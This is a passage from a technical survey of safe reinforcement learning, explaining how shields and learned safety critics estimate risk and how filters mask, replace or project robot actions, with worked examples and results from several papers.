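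The new experiments showed that a cautious shield can prevent the agent from exploring large parts of the environment even when they are safe. The shield treats an action with too little data the same way as one known to be risky. The frozen RCRL agent is an extreme case of this, so the problem is less specific to RCRL than Mitta and colleagues thought. One variant in the experiments used single estimated probabilities and a prior that gave each outcome a weight of 10. In a task where an ant has to walk around a predator, that agent almost never left the area around its starting point.

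To counteract excessive caution, Brorholt and colleagues switch the shield off in 5% of all steps and let the agent pick a random action from the full list, including blocked ones. When they restricted these random steps to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once it had one acceptable route, and in two of the five test environments it missed better ones. Despite the unprotected steps, in most environments the agents had about as many accidents during training as agents whose shield used the true probabilities. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses the same Dirichlet counts to calculate risk-averse values and adds an exploration bonus to offset the caution.

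The counting shield can make the final policies much safer, but it can also lower their reward. The figures here are averages over 100 runs per setting. In a task with a gravity well, the unshielded Q-learner earned a reward of 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. A shield with the true probabilities reduced this to 4.5%, with a reward of 19.86. The learned shield had a similar rate of 3.9%, but a reward of only 8.27. Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. With the ant and the predator, recomputing it every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 9.7% and lowered the reward.

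The same experiments cast doubt on short risk horizons like RCRL's two steps. In one environment, the agent starts by choosing between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping at every step, then follows the road it chose for 100 steps. With any horizon up to 75 steps, the shield let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes ended in an accident. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, the agent took the safe road and had no accidents. In the gravity task, lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps cut the unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

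## How is risk estimated when there are too many states to count?

A robot arm with two cameras almost never records the same image twice, so the counts used in the bridge example would almost never exceed one. Researchers therefore replace the counts with a safety critic, a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a risk estimate. Because similar inputs tend to give similar outputs, the network can also estimate risk in situations the robot hasn't encountered. This makes the method usable with camera images and joint angles, but the estimates aren't guaranteed to be correct.

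### Failure as a second value function

Geibel and Wysotzki showed in 2005 that the probability of failure is a value function, so a safety critic can learn it from failure signals much as other critics learn from rewards. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), a method for training robot arms on real hardware, uses a discounted version of this probability from earlier work on safety critics. Let $c$ be 1 if the robot is violating a safety constraint and 0 otherwise, and let $T$ be the number of steps until $c$ first equals 1. The discounted failure probability is the expected value of $\gamma^T$, where an episode without a violation contributes zero.

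The recursion follows from looking one step ahead. If the violation happens now, $T$ is 0 and the value is 1. If not, the robot is one step closer to whatever happens later, so the value is $\gamma$ times the value at the next state:

$$Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

The factor $(1-c)$ ends the calculation at the first violation. Without it, the formula would count repeated violations, so the result could exceed 1.

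To train the critic, the algorithm takes stored transitions, computes the right-hand side using the critic's estimate for the next state, and moves the critic's output towards that target. A slowly updated copy of the network usually supplies the next-state estimate, because otherwise the target would shift with every correction. Risk estimates spread backwards from the crash, just as value estimates spread back from the goal in the bridge example.

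### What discounting does to the number

With a discount below 1, the recursion has a single solution, but that solution is no longer the probability of failure. The table shows the risk a perfect critic would output for a failure that is certain to happen.

| Steps until the failure | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.95 | Discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
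| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.006 | 0.37 |

At a discount of 0.9, a certain failure 20 steps ahead gets the same score as a 12% chance of failing immediately. One can read the score as the probability of failing before a random deadline that arrives with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. On average, the deadline arrives after about ten steps at a discount of 0.9 and about a hundred at 0.99. A risk threshold of 0.1 therefore means little unless the discount is also known.

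Dropping the discount causes a different problem. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, point out that the probability of staying safe forever is typically zero in every state unless some policy keeps the system safe with probability 1. A robot with a 1% chance of falling at each step will fall eventually, wherever it starts, so the undiscounted number cannot tell a good position from a bad one. They look instead at how the probability of surviving $t$ steps shrinks as $t$ grows, which for large $t$ is approximately

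$$k \, \psi(s,a)\, \eta^t$$

Here $\eta$ is the per-step survival rate that the policy settles into, $\psi$ measures how safe a state and action are relative to others, and $k$ is a constant. Their algorithm learns $\eta$ and $\psi$ from transitions without a discount. In four simulated control tasks, it balanced reward and safety better than three other learning methods. But $\psi$ is a relative score with its highest value set to 1, so a threshold on $\psi$ alone does not correspond to a particular failure probability either.

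When the horizon is fixed, risk is an ordinary probability, the chance of failing within that many steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a classifier on recorded states of a simulated four-legged robot, each labeled by whether the robot stayed up for the next $H$ steps. Longer horizons caught more of the slow failures, in which a small stumble leads to a fall several steps later, but they were harder to learn and could make the filter too cautious.

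Over a long horizon, the chance of staying safe can become too small for a network to express easily. Such networks often end in a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. To output one in a million, the sigmoid needs an input of −13.8. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), which scores whole routines instead of single actions, raises the sigmoid's output to the second or fourth power. With the fourth power, an input of −3.4 gives the same one-in-a-million result.

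### The worst harm that the agent can still avoid

A reachability critic estimates how bad things will get if the agent behaves as safely as possible from the next step on. It needs a harm function $h(s)$ that is positive in unsafe states and grows with the severity of the violation. In safe states it is zero or negative, for example minus the distance to the nearest obstacle. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, a safety filter for humanoid robots, use the recursion

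$$Q_h(s,a) = \max\Big\{h(s),\; \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\Big\}$$

The worst harm along a path is the greater of the harm now and the worst harm later, and the agent picks its next action $a'$ to keep the later harm low. If the result is zero or less, at least one way of continuing avoids every violation. A robot with many joints cannot search all its actions for the one with the least harm, so another network, the backup actor, learns to propose it.

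Discounting distorts this number too. The training target in *FAITH* is

$$y = (1-\gamma_h)\,h(s) + \gamma_h \max\{h(s),\, Q_h(s',a')\}$$

which pulls the estimate towards the present harm. Suppose that $h$ is −1 in every safe state and +1 in a crash, and that an action makes a crash unavoidable 20 steps later. The correct value of that action is +1. With $\gamma_h = 0.9$ the recursion gives $-1 + 2 \times 0.9^{20}$, or about −0.76, so a filter that accepts negative values lets the action pass. The value turns positive only six steps before the crash, when it is too late. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$ it turns positive 68 steps before. A harm function that rises gradually as the robot approaches the obstacle would give earlier warning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the discount and the network's errors make the learned value a practical estimate and not a formal certificate.

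### Whose later behaviour counts

The failure-probability critic averages over the actions that the current policy would take next, while the reachability critic assumes the agent will take the safest ones. This difference is separate from whether a critic estimates probability or severity. For example, RCRL's count-based calculation estimates a probability but assumes the safest later actions.

Suppose a path runs along a cliff, and a policy that is still exploring has a 5% chance of stepping off the cliff at each step. With a discount of 0.95, the failure-probability critic gives the step onto the path a risk of 0.46, because the risk is calculated for an agent that keeps exploring there. If the agent can turn round and walk back, the risk under the safest later behaviour is zero. A filter with a threshold of 0.1 blocks the step under the first estimate and allows it under the second.

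A filter based on the current policy's risk is therefore strictest early in training, when the policy is poor, and relaxes as the policy improves. It may also block the practice the policy needs to improve. A filter based on the safest behaviour gives the agent much more freedom, because it allows any action after which the agent can still escape, but it relies on a fallback policy to carry out the escape. If the fallback policy is worse than the critic assumes, or the critic slightly misjudges the last point from which escape is possible, the filter allows the agent to enter states from which it cannot escape.

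The reachability critic also has trouble with randomness. The recursion in *FAITH* is for deterministic environments, where each action has one outcome. Jang and colleagues argue that model-free critics of this kind do not capture the randomness of real robots, and that their scores are not tied to an actual probability of staying safe.

### Why the critic is hard to train

Failures are rare and become rarer as the policy improves. Ju and colleagues warn that the critic may then train on almost nothing but safe transitions and lose what it learned about failures, so they keep safe and unsafe transitions in separate replay buffers and draw a fixed share of every training batch from each buffer.

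This should reduce forgetting in the critic, but it also raises the critic's risk estimates. If 1% of the recorded states precede a failure and the batches contain equal numbers of both kinds, a classifier learns to assign a 50% risk to a state whose true risk is 1%. Ju and colleagues also give less weight to failures that lie further ahead, which lowers the estimates. The estimates can still rank states correctly, but they need recalibrating before anyone can read them as probabilities.

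A yes-or-no failure signal also gives the critic little information to learn from. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees* that a cost of 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere is valid in theory but provides few informative gradients, the slopes that a network follows as it learns. Smoother costs are easier to learn but can blur the boundary of the safe region. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, where they studied reachability critics whose harm function is a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels. In a simulated car task, the critic gave all the sampled actions similarly high safety scores. After they smoothed the harm function, it scored about half of the sampled actions as less safe.

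The correct risk estimate also changes as the policy changes. The failure-probability recursion can account for this because it recomputes the target with the current policy's next action each time it reuses a transition. A label such as "fell within $H$ steps" records what happened under an older policy, and it stays in the buffer after the policy has learned to recover.

Estimates are least reliable for actions missing from the training data. Nakamura and colleagues explain that a reachability critic usually trains on the actions of its own cautious policy. If a robot should lift an open bag without spilling, the critic's training data may not include any grasps of the bag, even though the filter has to evaluate them. The researchers added actions from the task policy to the training data. Together with the smoother harm function and a gentler filter, this raised the rate of safe task completion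 on a real arm from 38% to 80%. Since the comparison changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much the additional data contributed.

Jang and colleagues found the same weakness with a robot arm pouring almonds into a pan. At each step, a policy trained on demonstrations proposed 50 actions, and their critic ranked them by safety. Choosing highly ranked actions generally made the robot safer and more successful, but the top-ranked action was an exception, and the tenth worked best. They attribute this to actions unlike those in the data. An action can rank first because it is the safest or because the critic greatly overestimates its safety, so always choosing the top action favors the critic's errors as well as safe actions.

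A similar selection effect makes critics underestimate danger during training. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, start from the fact that the lowest of several noisy estimates is on average too low:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a'}\big(Q_C(s',a') + \text{noise}\big)\Big] \le \min_{a'} Q_C(s',a')$$

Suppose five actions all have a true risk of 0.1, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest estimate is about 0.04 on average. The recursion passes this underestimate back to earlier states, and a policy that looks for actions with low estimated risk makes it worse.

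Gao and colleagues checked this for two constrained algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian. They compared the critics' estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy and found that the estimates were consistently and significantly too low. Their method for correcting this stores the unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an artificial cost to new states that resemble them. It increases this added cost when the critic underestimates the observed costs and reduces it when the critic overestimates them.

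### From an estimate to a belief

All the critics described so far return a single number, which cannot show whether the critic was trained on a thousand similar situations or none. For counts, the Dirichlet distribution supplied this information, but a network needs a substitute.

The most common method is an ensemble, a group of critics that start from different random weights. Their estimates should be similar where data are plentiful and are more likely to differ where data are scarce. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest cost estimate in the ensemble, so that a single critic's underestimate cannot get an action approved. Ju and colleagues average the most pessimistic estimates instead. Either rule also offsets some of the underestimation that Gao and colleagues measured. But the amount of disagreement doesn't prove whether an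 action is safe. Critics may disagree only because data are scarce, and critics with the same design and data can share the same mistake.

*BCPPO* (2026) therefore uses the average of its ensemble to control the expected cost, and adds the ensemble's disagreement to the policy's objective as a separate penalty. This penalty can discourage unfamiliar actions without inflating their estimated cost.

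A distributional critic estimates how much costs vary by chance, not how uncertain its own predictions are. It predicts the distribution of possible costs, usually as a list of quantiles, instead of only the mean. The policy from the budget example, which has a cost of zero in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth, has a mean cost of 25. Its conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average over the worst tenth of outcomes, is 250. A distributional critic can capture this difference, but its predictions for unfamiliar actions can be as wrong as any other critic's.

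An ensemble of distributional critics covers both kinds of uncertainty. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) computes a confidence bound for each quantile from the critics' disagreement and combines the bounds with CVaR. It also discards the lowest quantiles of the predicted cost, again to counter underestimation. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a similar ensemble but uses the lower confidence bound of the cost, so its agent explores with optimistic cost estimates for unfamiliar actions. Whether a safety belief makes an agent cautious therefore depends on whether the algorithm uses the belief's upper or lower bound.

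### Conservative Safety Critics

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a single critic to overestimate the probability of failure. Their agent needs only a signal when a catastrophic failure happens, not a model, a safe controller or a list of unsafe states. They accept that such an agent has to fail a few times before it can learn about failure.

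The critic minimises this loss:

$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy would choose, and the second lowers the estimated risk of actions in the replay buffer $D$. These two terms cancel if the policy chooses the same mix of actions as the buffer contains. The last term is the usual squared distance from the target $y$, over transitions in the buffer.

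Setting the derivative to zero for a single state and action shows the size of the effect:

$$Q_C(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\pi_D(a \mid s)$ is the action's share of the recorded actions in that state. With $\alpha = 0.05$, an action that the policy picks 40% of the time but that makes up only 10% of the data has its risk raised by 0.15. This is a crude measure of ignorance, and it requires only one network. The formula also shows a limitation. An action that makes up 40% of the data and that the policy now picks 10% of the time has its risk lowered by about 0.04. So the critic overestimates risk on average over the policy's actions, but not necessarily for each one.

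The estimate limits both the policy update and the actions that the agent may execute. During exploration, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and looks for one whose estimated risk is at most

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\big(\chi - \hat V_C\big)$$

where $\chi$ is the permitted failure probability per episode and $\hat V_C$ is the recent failure rate. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold can be remarkably strict. With a discount of 0.99, a permitted rate of 3% and a recent rate of 1%, it is 0.0002. If the recent rate exceeds the permitted one, the threshold turns negative, and the agent normally has to settle for the least risky action it has drawn.

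Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability after each policy update is at most

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right)$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimation, $\delta$ limits how much one update may change the policy, and $\epsilon_C$ is the most that the new policy's actions can change the expected risk in any state. A more pessimistic critic lowers the bound because $\Delta$ is subtracted.

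However, the fraction inside the brackets can push the bound far above 1, the highest possible probability. With a discount of 0.99 and both $\delta$ and $\epsilon_C$ at 0.01, the fraction is about 0.14, and the factor in front of the brackets multiplies it to about 14. The critic would have to overestimate by about 0.14 on average to cancel the fraction. The theorem explains why pessimism helps, but with ordinary settings it may not give a useful guarantee.

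The experiments covered five simulated tasks. A point-shaped agent and a car had to avoid traps in a maze, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or without leaving a marked area, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. With a permitted failure rate of 3%, the conservative critic reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, and the agents earned similar or higher rewards. One baseline, which used an ensemble of critics to estimate uncertainty, also approached zero failures, but much later in training than the conservative critic. The results are averages over only four random seeds, and all agents in the walking task started from a controller that could already stand.

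When Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the permitted failure rate to zero, the agents still failed quite a few times. The researchers attribute these failures to the critic's errors early in training, which their theorem does not fully account for. The failure rate took about 500 episodes to drop below the chosen thresholds.

### Measuring calibration

A critic is calibrated if its numbers match how often things go wrong, so that about one in ten of the actions it rates at 10% ends in failure. Shithil and Liu tested this for a critic that estimates its own ignorance in a single pass. Instead of one number, their network outputs the four parameters of a distribution over the risk: a mean $m$, a strength of evidence $\nu$, and two parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that describe the noise. The risk estimate is the sigmoid of $m$, and the uncertainty about that mean is

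$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The evidence $\nu$ acts as the total count in a Dirichlet distribution, but the network has to estimate it from how similar inputs behaved. An extra loss term penalises the network for outputting high evidence when its prediction is far off. To test this, the critic was trained on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 recorded trajectories from one region where failures occur. The uncertainty in that region fell as the data increased.

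The main calibration test used a real robot arm that plugs a USB connector into a socket. The changed conditions added distracting objects and new cable layouts. The comparison included an ensemble and a dropout critic, which repeats its prediction with random parts of the network switched off. AUROC measures how well a score separates two classes of cases, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted confidence and observed frequency.

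| Critic | AUROC, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | AUROC, changed | Calibration error, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Ensemble | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Evidence-based | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.09 |

The ensemble separates the cases almost as well as the evidence-based critic, but its risk estimates are far less reliable. That may not matter to an engineer who sets a threshold by trial and error, but one who wants at most a 5% risk would be badly misled. The scores have no error bars, though, and the dropout critic is unexpectedly better calibrated under changed conditions than under familiar ones, which suggests that the scores depend partly on the mix of cases in each test.

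The low error may also not carry over to other tasks, because the critic learns the average logit (the inverse sigmoid of the probability) rather than the average probability. If the target is 0.99 in a tenth of similar cases and 0.01 in the rest, the average probability is about 0.11, but the average logit corresponds to a risk of only 0.025. This difference matters when failures are rare. The critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* avoids the problem by comparing its output with the target as a probability.

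Despite its good calibration, the evidence-based critic still missed unsafe trajectories. Under changed conditions in the USB task, it detected 57% of the unsafe trajectories and correctly classified 91% of the safe ones, compared with 51% and 65% for a critic that returns a single number. In a simulated task where the robot fits a nut onto a peg, the evidence-based critic detected fewer than half of the unsafe trajectories under changed conditions.

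Adding the uncertainty to the filter still made training much safer. Shithil and Liu let a fallback policy take over when either the risk or the uncertainty exceeded its threshold. The table shows the average number of unsafe events during training, over three three-hour sessions on the real arm and five runs of each simulated task. All three filters used the same fallback policy.

| Filter | USB plug (real) | Removing a block (simulated) | Fitting a nut (simulated) |
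|---|---|---|---|
| Single-number critic | 35 | 220 | 358 |
| Evidence-based critic, risk only | 32 | 234 | 360 |
| Evidence-based critic, risk and uncertainty | 15 | 154 | 310 |

Without the uncertainty, the more elaborate critic was no better than the simple one, so the improvement comes from detecting when the risk estimate is unreliable. The final policy for the USB task also succeeded in 83% of attempts, compared with 66% when the filter used risk alone. Part of the gain in safety may come from more frequent overrides, because a filter that also intervenes when uncertainty is high will override in every situation where a risk-only filter with the same threshold would, and possibly in others. Comparing the two filters at equal override rates would show how much of the improvement comes from better timing.

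## How does a filter change the action that the policy proposes?

A risk estimate can identify a dangerous action, but a filter also needs a rule for what the agent does instead. Krasowski and colleagues sort the existing rules into masking, replacement and projection. Masking removes unacceptable actions before the policy chooses. Replacement swaps a rejected proposal for another action, and projection moves it to the nearest acceptable one. Their survey covers filters that use a model to prove an action safe. The same rules also work with a learned risk estimate, but the agent's actions are then no longer proven safe.

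### Masking, replacement and projection

Let $\hat\rho(s,a)$ be the estimated risk, $\epsilon$ the risk threshold, and $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ the set of actions whose estimated risk is at most $\epsilon$. With a finite list of actions, masking sets the probability of every other action to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \pi(b \mid s)} \quad \text{for } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

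Replacement executes the proposed action $a$ if it is acceptable and a substitute $\psi(s)$ if it is not:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \hat\rho(s,a) \le \epsilon \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The substitute can be a random acceptable action or the choice of a fallback policy. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{b \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \lVert b - a \rVert$$

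Suppose a delivery robot is driving towards an obstacle and can choose among five speeds, where a negative speed means reversing. The threshold is 10%, and the fallback policy always reverses at full speed. The table shows how often the robot proposes each speed and how often it executes that speed under each rule.

| Speed | Estimated risk | Proposed | Masking | Random replacement | Fallback replacement | Projection |
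|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 5% | 15% | 50% | 38% | 15% | 85% |
| −0.5 | 2% | 10% | 33% | 33% | 10% | 10% |
| −1 | 1% | 5% | 17% | 28% | 75% | 5% |

Every rule blocks the two forward speeds, but the robot behaves differently under each. Masking preserves the policy's relative probabilities for the remaining speeds, so the robot remains three times as likely to stand still as to reverse at full speed. Random replacement makes these probabilities more even. The robot mostly drives away from the obstacle under the fallback policy and mostly stops in front of it under projection.

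Projection changes the proposal least but leaves the most risk. The average risk of an executed action is 4.5% with projection, 3.3% with masking, 2.9% with random replacement and 1.7% with the fallback policy, compared with 31% without a filter. Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that projection usually puts the action right on the border of the acceptable set, which often leaves few acceptable actions at the next step. A small numerical error can also push the action over the border. They suggest projecting to a point some distance inside the set.

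### Discrete actions, continuous actions and time limits

Masking suits a short list of actions. The filter checks each action once, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the list. Projection may not make sense there, because it is unclear whether "open the door" is closer to "turn left" or to "wait".

When actions are continuous, the filter cannot check every one. Krasowski and colleagues propose a form of masking that shrinks the whole range of actions to fit inside the acceptable range. Their formula requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre. If the delivery robot can choose any speed between −1 and 1, and speeds up to 0.2 are acceptable, the largest acceptable range centred on 0 is −0.2 to 0.2. The formula scales a proposed speed of 0.8 to 0.16, but it also scales a harmless −0.5 to −0.1, so the robot can no longer reverse quickly. The filter can instead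 draw actions from the policy until one passes, which gives the same probabilities as masking out the unacceptable actions, without listing the acceptable ones.

Krasowski and colleagues found that replacement was the easiest of the three methods to implement for continuous actions. Projection requires solving an optimisation problem at every step, and they recommend it mainly to engineers who already have a suitable mathematical description of the safe actions.

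Projection becomes very cheap if the constraint is linear in the action. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) uses this property to correct actions with a few vector products and a maximum. If the estimate has the form $c(s) + g(s)^\top a$ and must not exceed $\epsilon$, the nearest acceptable action is

$$a_{\text{exec}} = a - \max\left\{0,\; \frac{c(s) + g(s)^\top a - \epsilon}{\lVert g(s) \rVert^2}\right\} g(s)$$

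For the delivery robot, let the estimated risk be $0.08 + 0.1a$, where $a$ is the speed. A proposed speed of 0.8 has a risk of 0.16, which exceeds the threshold of 0.1 by 0.06. Dividing this excess by $0.1^2$ and multiplying by 0.1 gives a correction of 0.6, so the robot drives at 0.2. The paper also reports replacing the linear estimate with a general neural network and using gradient descent to search for an acceptable action. This worked, but the search could end in a local minimum, and its convergence was unreliable.

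A fallback policy is the choice least likely to exceed a tight time limit, because it supplies a single action and its computation time does not depend on how many actions exist. Krasowski and colleagues call it the only feasible option when computing the set of safe actions takes too long. A closed-form projection or a single pass through a trained network can also be fast enough.

### Restricting what the policy can sample

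*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) describes an early masking filter built around a safety critic. Its algorithm, SQRL, first trains the critic and a task policy in an environment where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator. It then moves both to a harder task, where the critic restricts the policy while the policy continues to learn.

At each step of the second phase, the algorithm draws several actions from the policy, discards those above the risk threshold and picks one of the rest, favoring actions to which the policy assigns higher probability. If all of them exceed the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. Srinivasan and colleagues report that these last-resort actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the episode. SQRL is not purely a filter, because its training objective also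 includes a term that trains the policy to propose acceptable actions.

During pretraining, the algorithm picks actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold. If the agent stayed far from danger, the critic would have no training data from near the boundary, and its estimates would be unreliable when the harder task brought the agent closer to it.

The experiments covered three simulated tasks. In a navigation task, the agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way around them. A four-legged robot learned to run at 0.4 metres per second after practising at 0.3. A robot hand with 24 joints learned to turn a cube by 135 degrees after practising quarter turns. With SQRL, the agent fell into the lava in 1% of cases during the second phase. The four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time with SQRL, and about three times as often when the same learner had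 no safety critic. The hand dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, but the learner without a critic became better at turning it. The filter was probably too cautious for that task.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in the second phase keeps its discounted failure probability below the threshold, under assumptions that they do not claim hold in their experiments. The critic must be exactly right for every state and action it has been trained on, and the pretraining data must cover everything that the agent meets later. Any action that can lead directly to a failure must do so with a probability above the threshold. This last assumption excludes the slippery bridge in the earlier example, where a robot next to the edge has a 1% chance of slipping off. If the threshold is 10%, that risk is too small for the theorem to apply, even though a robot that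 takes it many times is likely to fall.

In theory, the critic should estimate the risk of an agent whose later actions also pass through the filter. But early in training the critic overestimated risk so much that it rejected most safe actions, so the implementation calculates the critic's targets with later actions from the unfiltered policy. These estimates are likely to be too high wherever the filter would have prevented a failure.

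### Switching to a recovery policy

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) replaces proposed actions that it estimates to be too risky. It trains a task policy for reward only and a separate recovery policy to lower the estimated risk. If the estimated risk of the task policy's action exceeds the threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action for that step. The task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an acceptable action.

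Before training starts, the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded accidents. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. The recordings don't need to show how to do the task. In a task where a robot arm must pull a block out from among others without toppling any, 363 of the 20,000 recorded transitions showed a violation. Performance remained good with only 1,000 transitions but dropped sharply without pretraining.

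Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot, which had to use camera images to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. They scored each method by dividing the number of successes plus one by the number of violations plus one, counted over all of training. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in simulation and 3 times as high on the real robot. The simulated comparison included SQRL, and nearly all the methods used the same pretrained critic, so the difference comes mostly from how each method used the risk estimate. On the real robot, the only competitors were an unconstrained learner and a Lagrangian method, with three runs each.

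The ratio does not show how safe an agent is in absolute terms. An agent with 9 successes and no violations scores 10, the same as one with 99 successes and 9 violations, but an engineer with a fragile robot would not consider them equivalent.

How well the filter works also depends on the recovery policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues tried a model-free version, in which a network learns actions with low estimated risk, and a model-based version, which plans several steps ahead with a learned model of the surroundings. Both did well in the navigation tasks. In the harder block tasks, only the model-based version clearly beat the other methods. The researchers suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic.

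In the block task without a moving obstacle, the recovery policy was already in control for 95% of the violations in the model-free version and 98% in the model-based one. The critic had flagged the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the accident, possibly because the warning came too late. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was in control for 0% of the violations, so the critic had failed to flag the danger every time. A better recovery policy would not have prevented the surgical robot's violations, while an earlier warning or a call to a human supervisor might have helped in the block task.

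### FAITH: a network that corrects the action

FAITH, a filter by Zhang and colleagues, approximates projection with a neural network. The network receives the state and the proposed action and outputs a correction, which the filter adds to the proposed action. This avoids a search at every step, which takes a lot of computation for a robot with many joints.

The filter uses the reachability critic from the previous section and accepts actions whose predicted harm $Q_h(s,a)$ is zero or less. The network learns by minimising

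$$\lVert a_{\text{exec}} - a \rVert^2 + \lambda \max\{0,\; Q_h(s, a_{\text{exec}}) + \delta\}$$

where $a$ is the proposed action and $\delta$ is a safety margin. The squared distance keeps the correction small, and the other term penalises predicted harm above $-\delta$. The weight $\lambda$ has to be large enough. Suppose the delivery robot proposes a speed of 0.8, the margin is zero, and the predicted harm of speed $a$ is $a - 0.2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the minimum lies at a speed of 0.6, which is still unsafe. From $\lambda = 1.2$ upwards, it lies exactly at 0.2, the same result as projection.

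The task policy learns with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm, and its objective contains only the task reward. It learns in the filtered environment, so the outcome of each proposed action reflects any correction by the filter. The critic and the filter learn from a replay buffer that keeps old unsafe and borderline transitions. The cautious backup actor takes over in some trajectories so that the critic also learns from the consequences of cautious actions.

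Zhang and colleagues first tested FAITH on a double integrator, a point on a line that the agent can only accelerate or brake. The point has to stay between −1 and 1, but the reward is highest at −2 and 2. A point at 0.8 moving toward 1 at a speed of 0.8 needs a distance of 0.32 to stop but has only 0.2, so a violation is unavoidable. From starts where a violation was avoidable, FAITH had none in any of three training runs, and its average return was −220.6, compared with −219.4 for the optimal controller. From the other starts, its average peak harm was 0.1499, the same as the optimum to four decimal places.

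In a Safety Gym task in which a car drives in circles, FAITH also had no violations, while every competing method had some. FAITH's average return was 19.2. When the task policy learned without the filter, which was added only afterwards, the return fell to 9.0 and 1.6% of episodes were unsafe. Another variant replaced the filter network with a search through 1,025 random actions at each step. It was 18 times slower and had violations in 3.1% of episodes.

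The largest test used a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot had to keep its whole body out of a protected region representing the space around a person. Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with the unfiltered walking policy and with a conventional filter that corrects the walking speed using a simplified model of the robot. The table shows two settings of the conventional filter. Each result covers 4,096 episodes.

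| Controller | Walking: safe episodes | Walking: return | After a push: safe episodes | After a push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Conventional filter, strictest setting | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Conventional filter, looser setting | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

In the walking task, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered policy's return and had about 2 unsafe episodes. The looser conventional filter had nearly the same return but about 12 unsafe episodes. FAITH's safety advantage over that filter is smaller than its advantage over the unfiltered policy.

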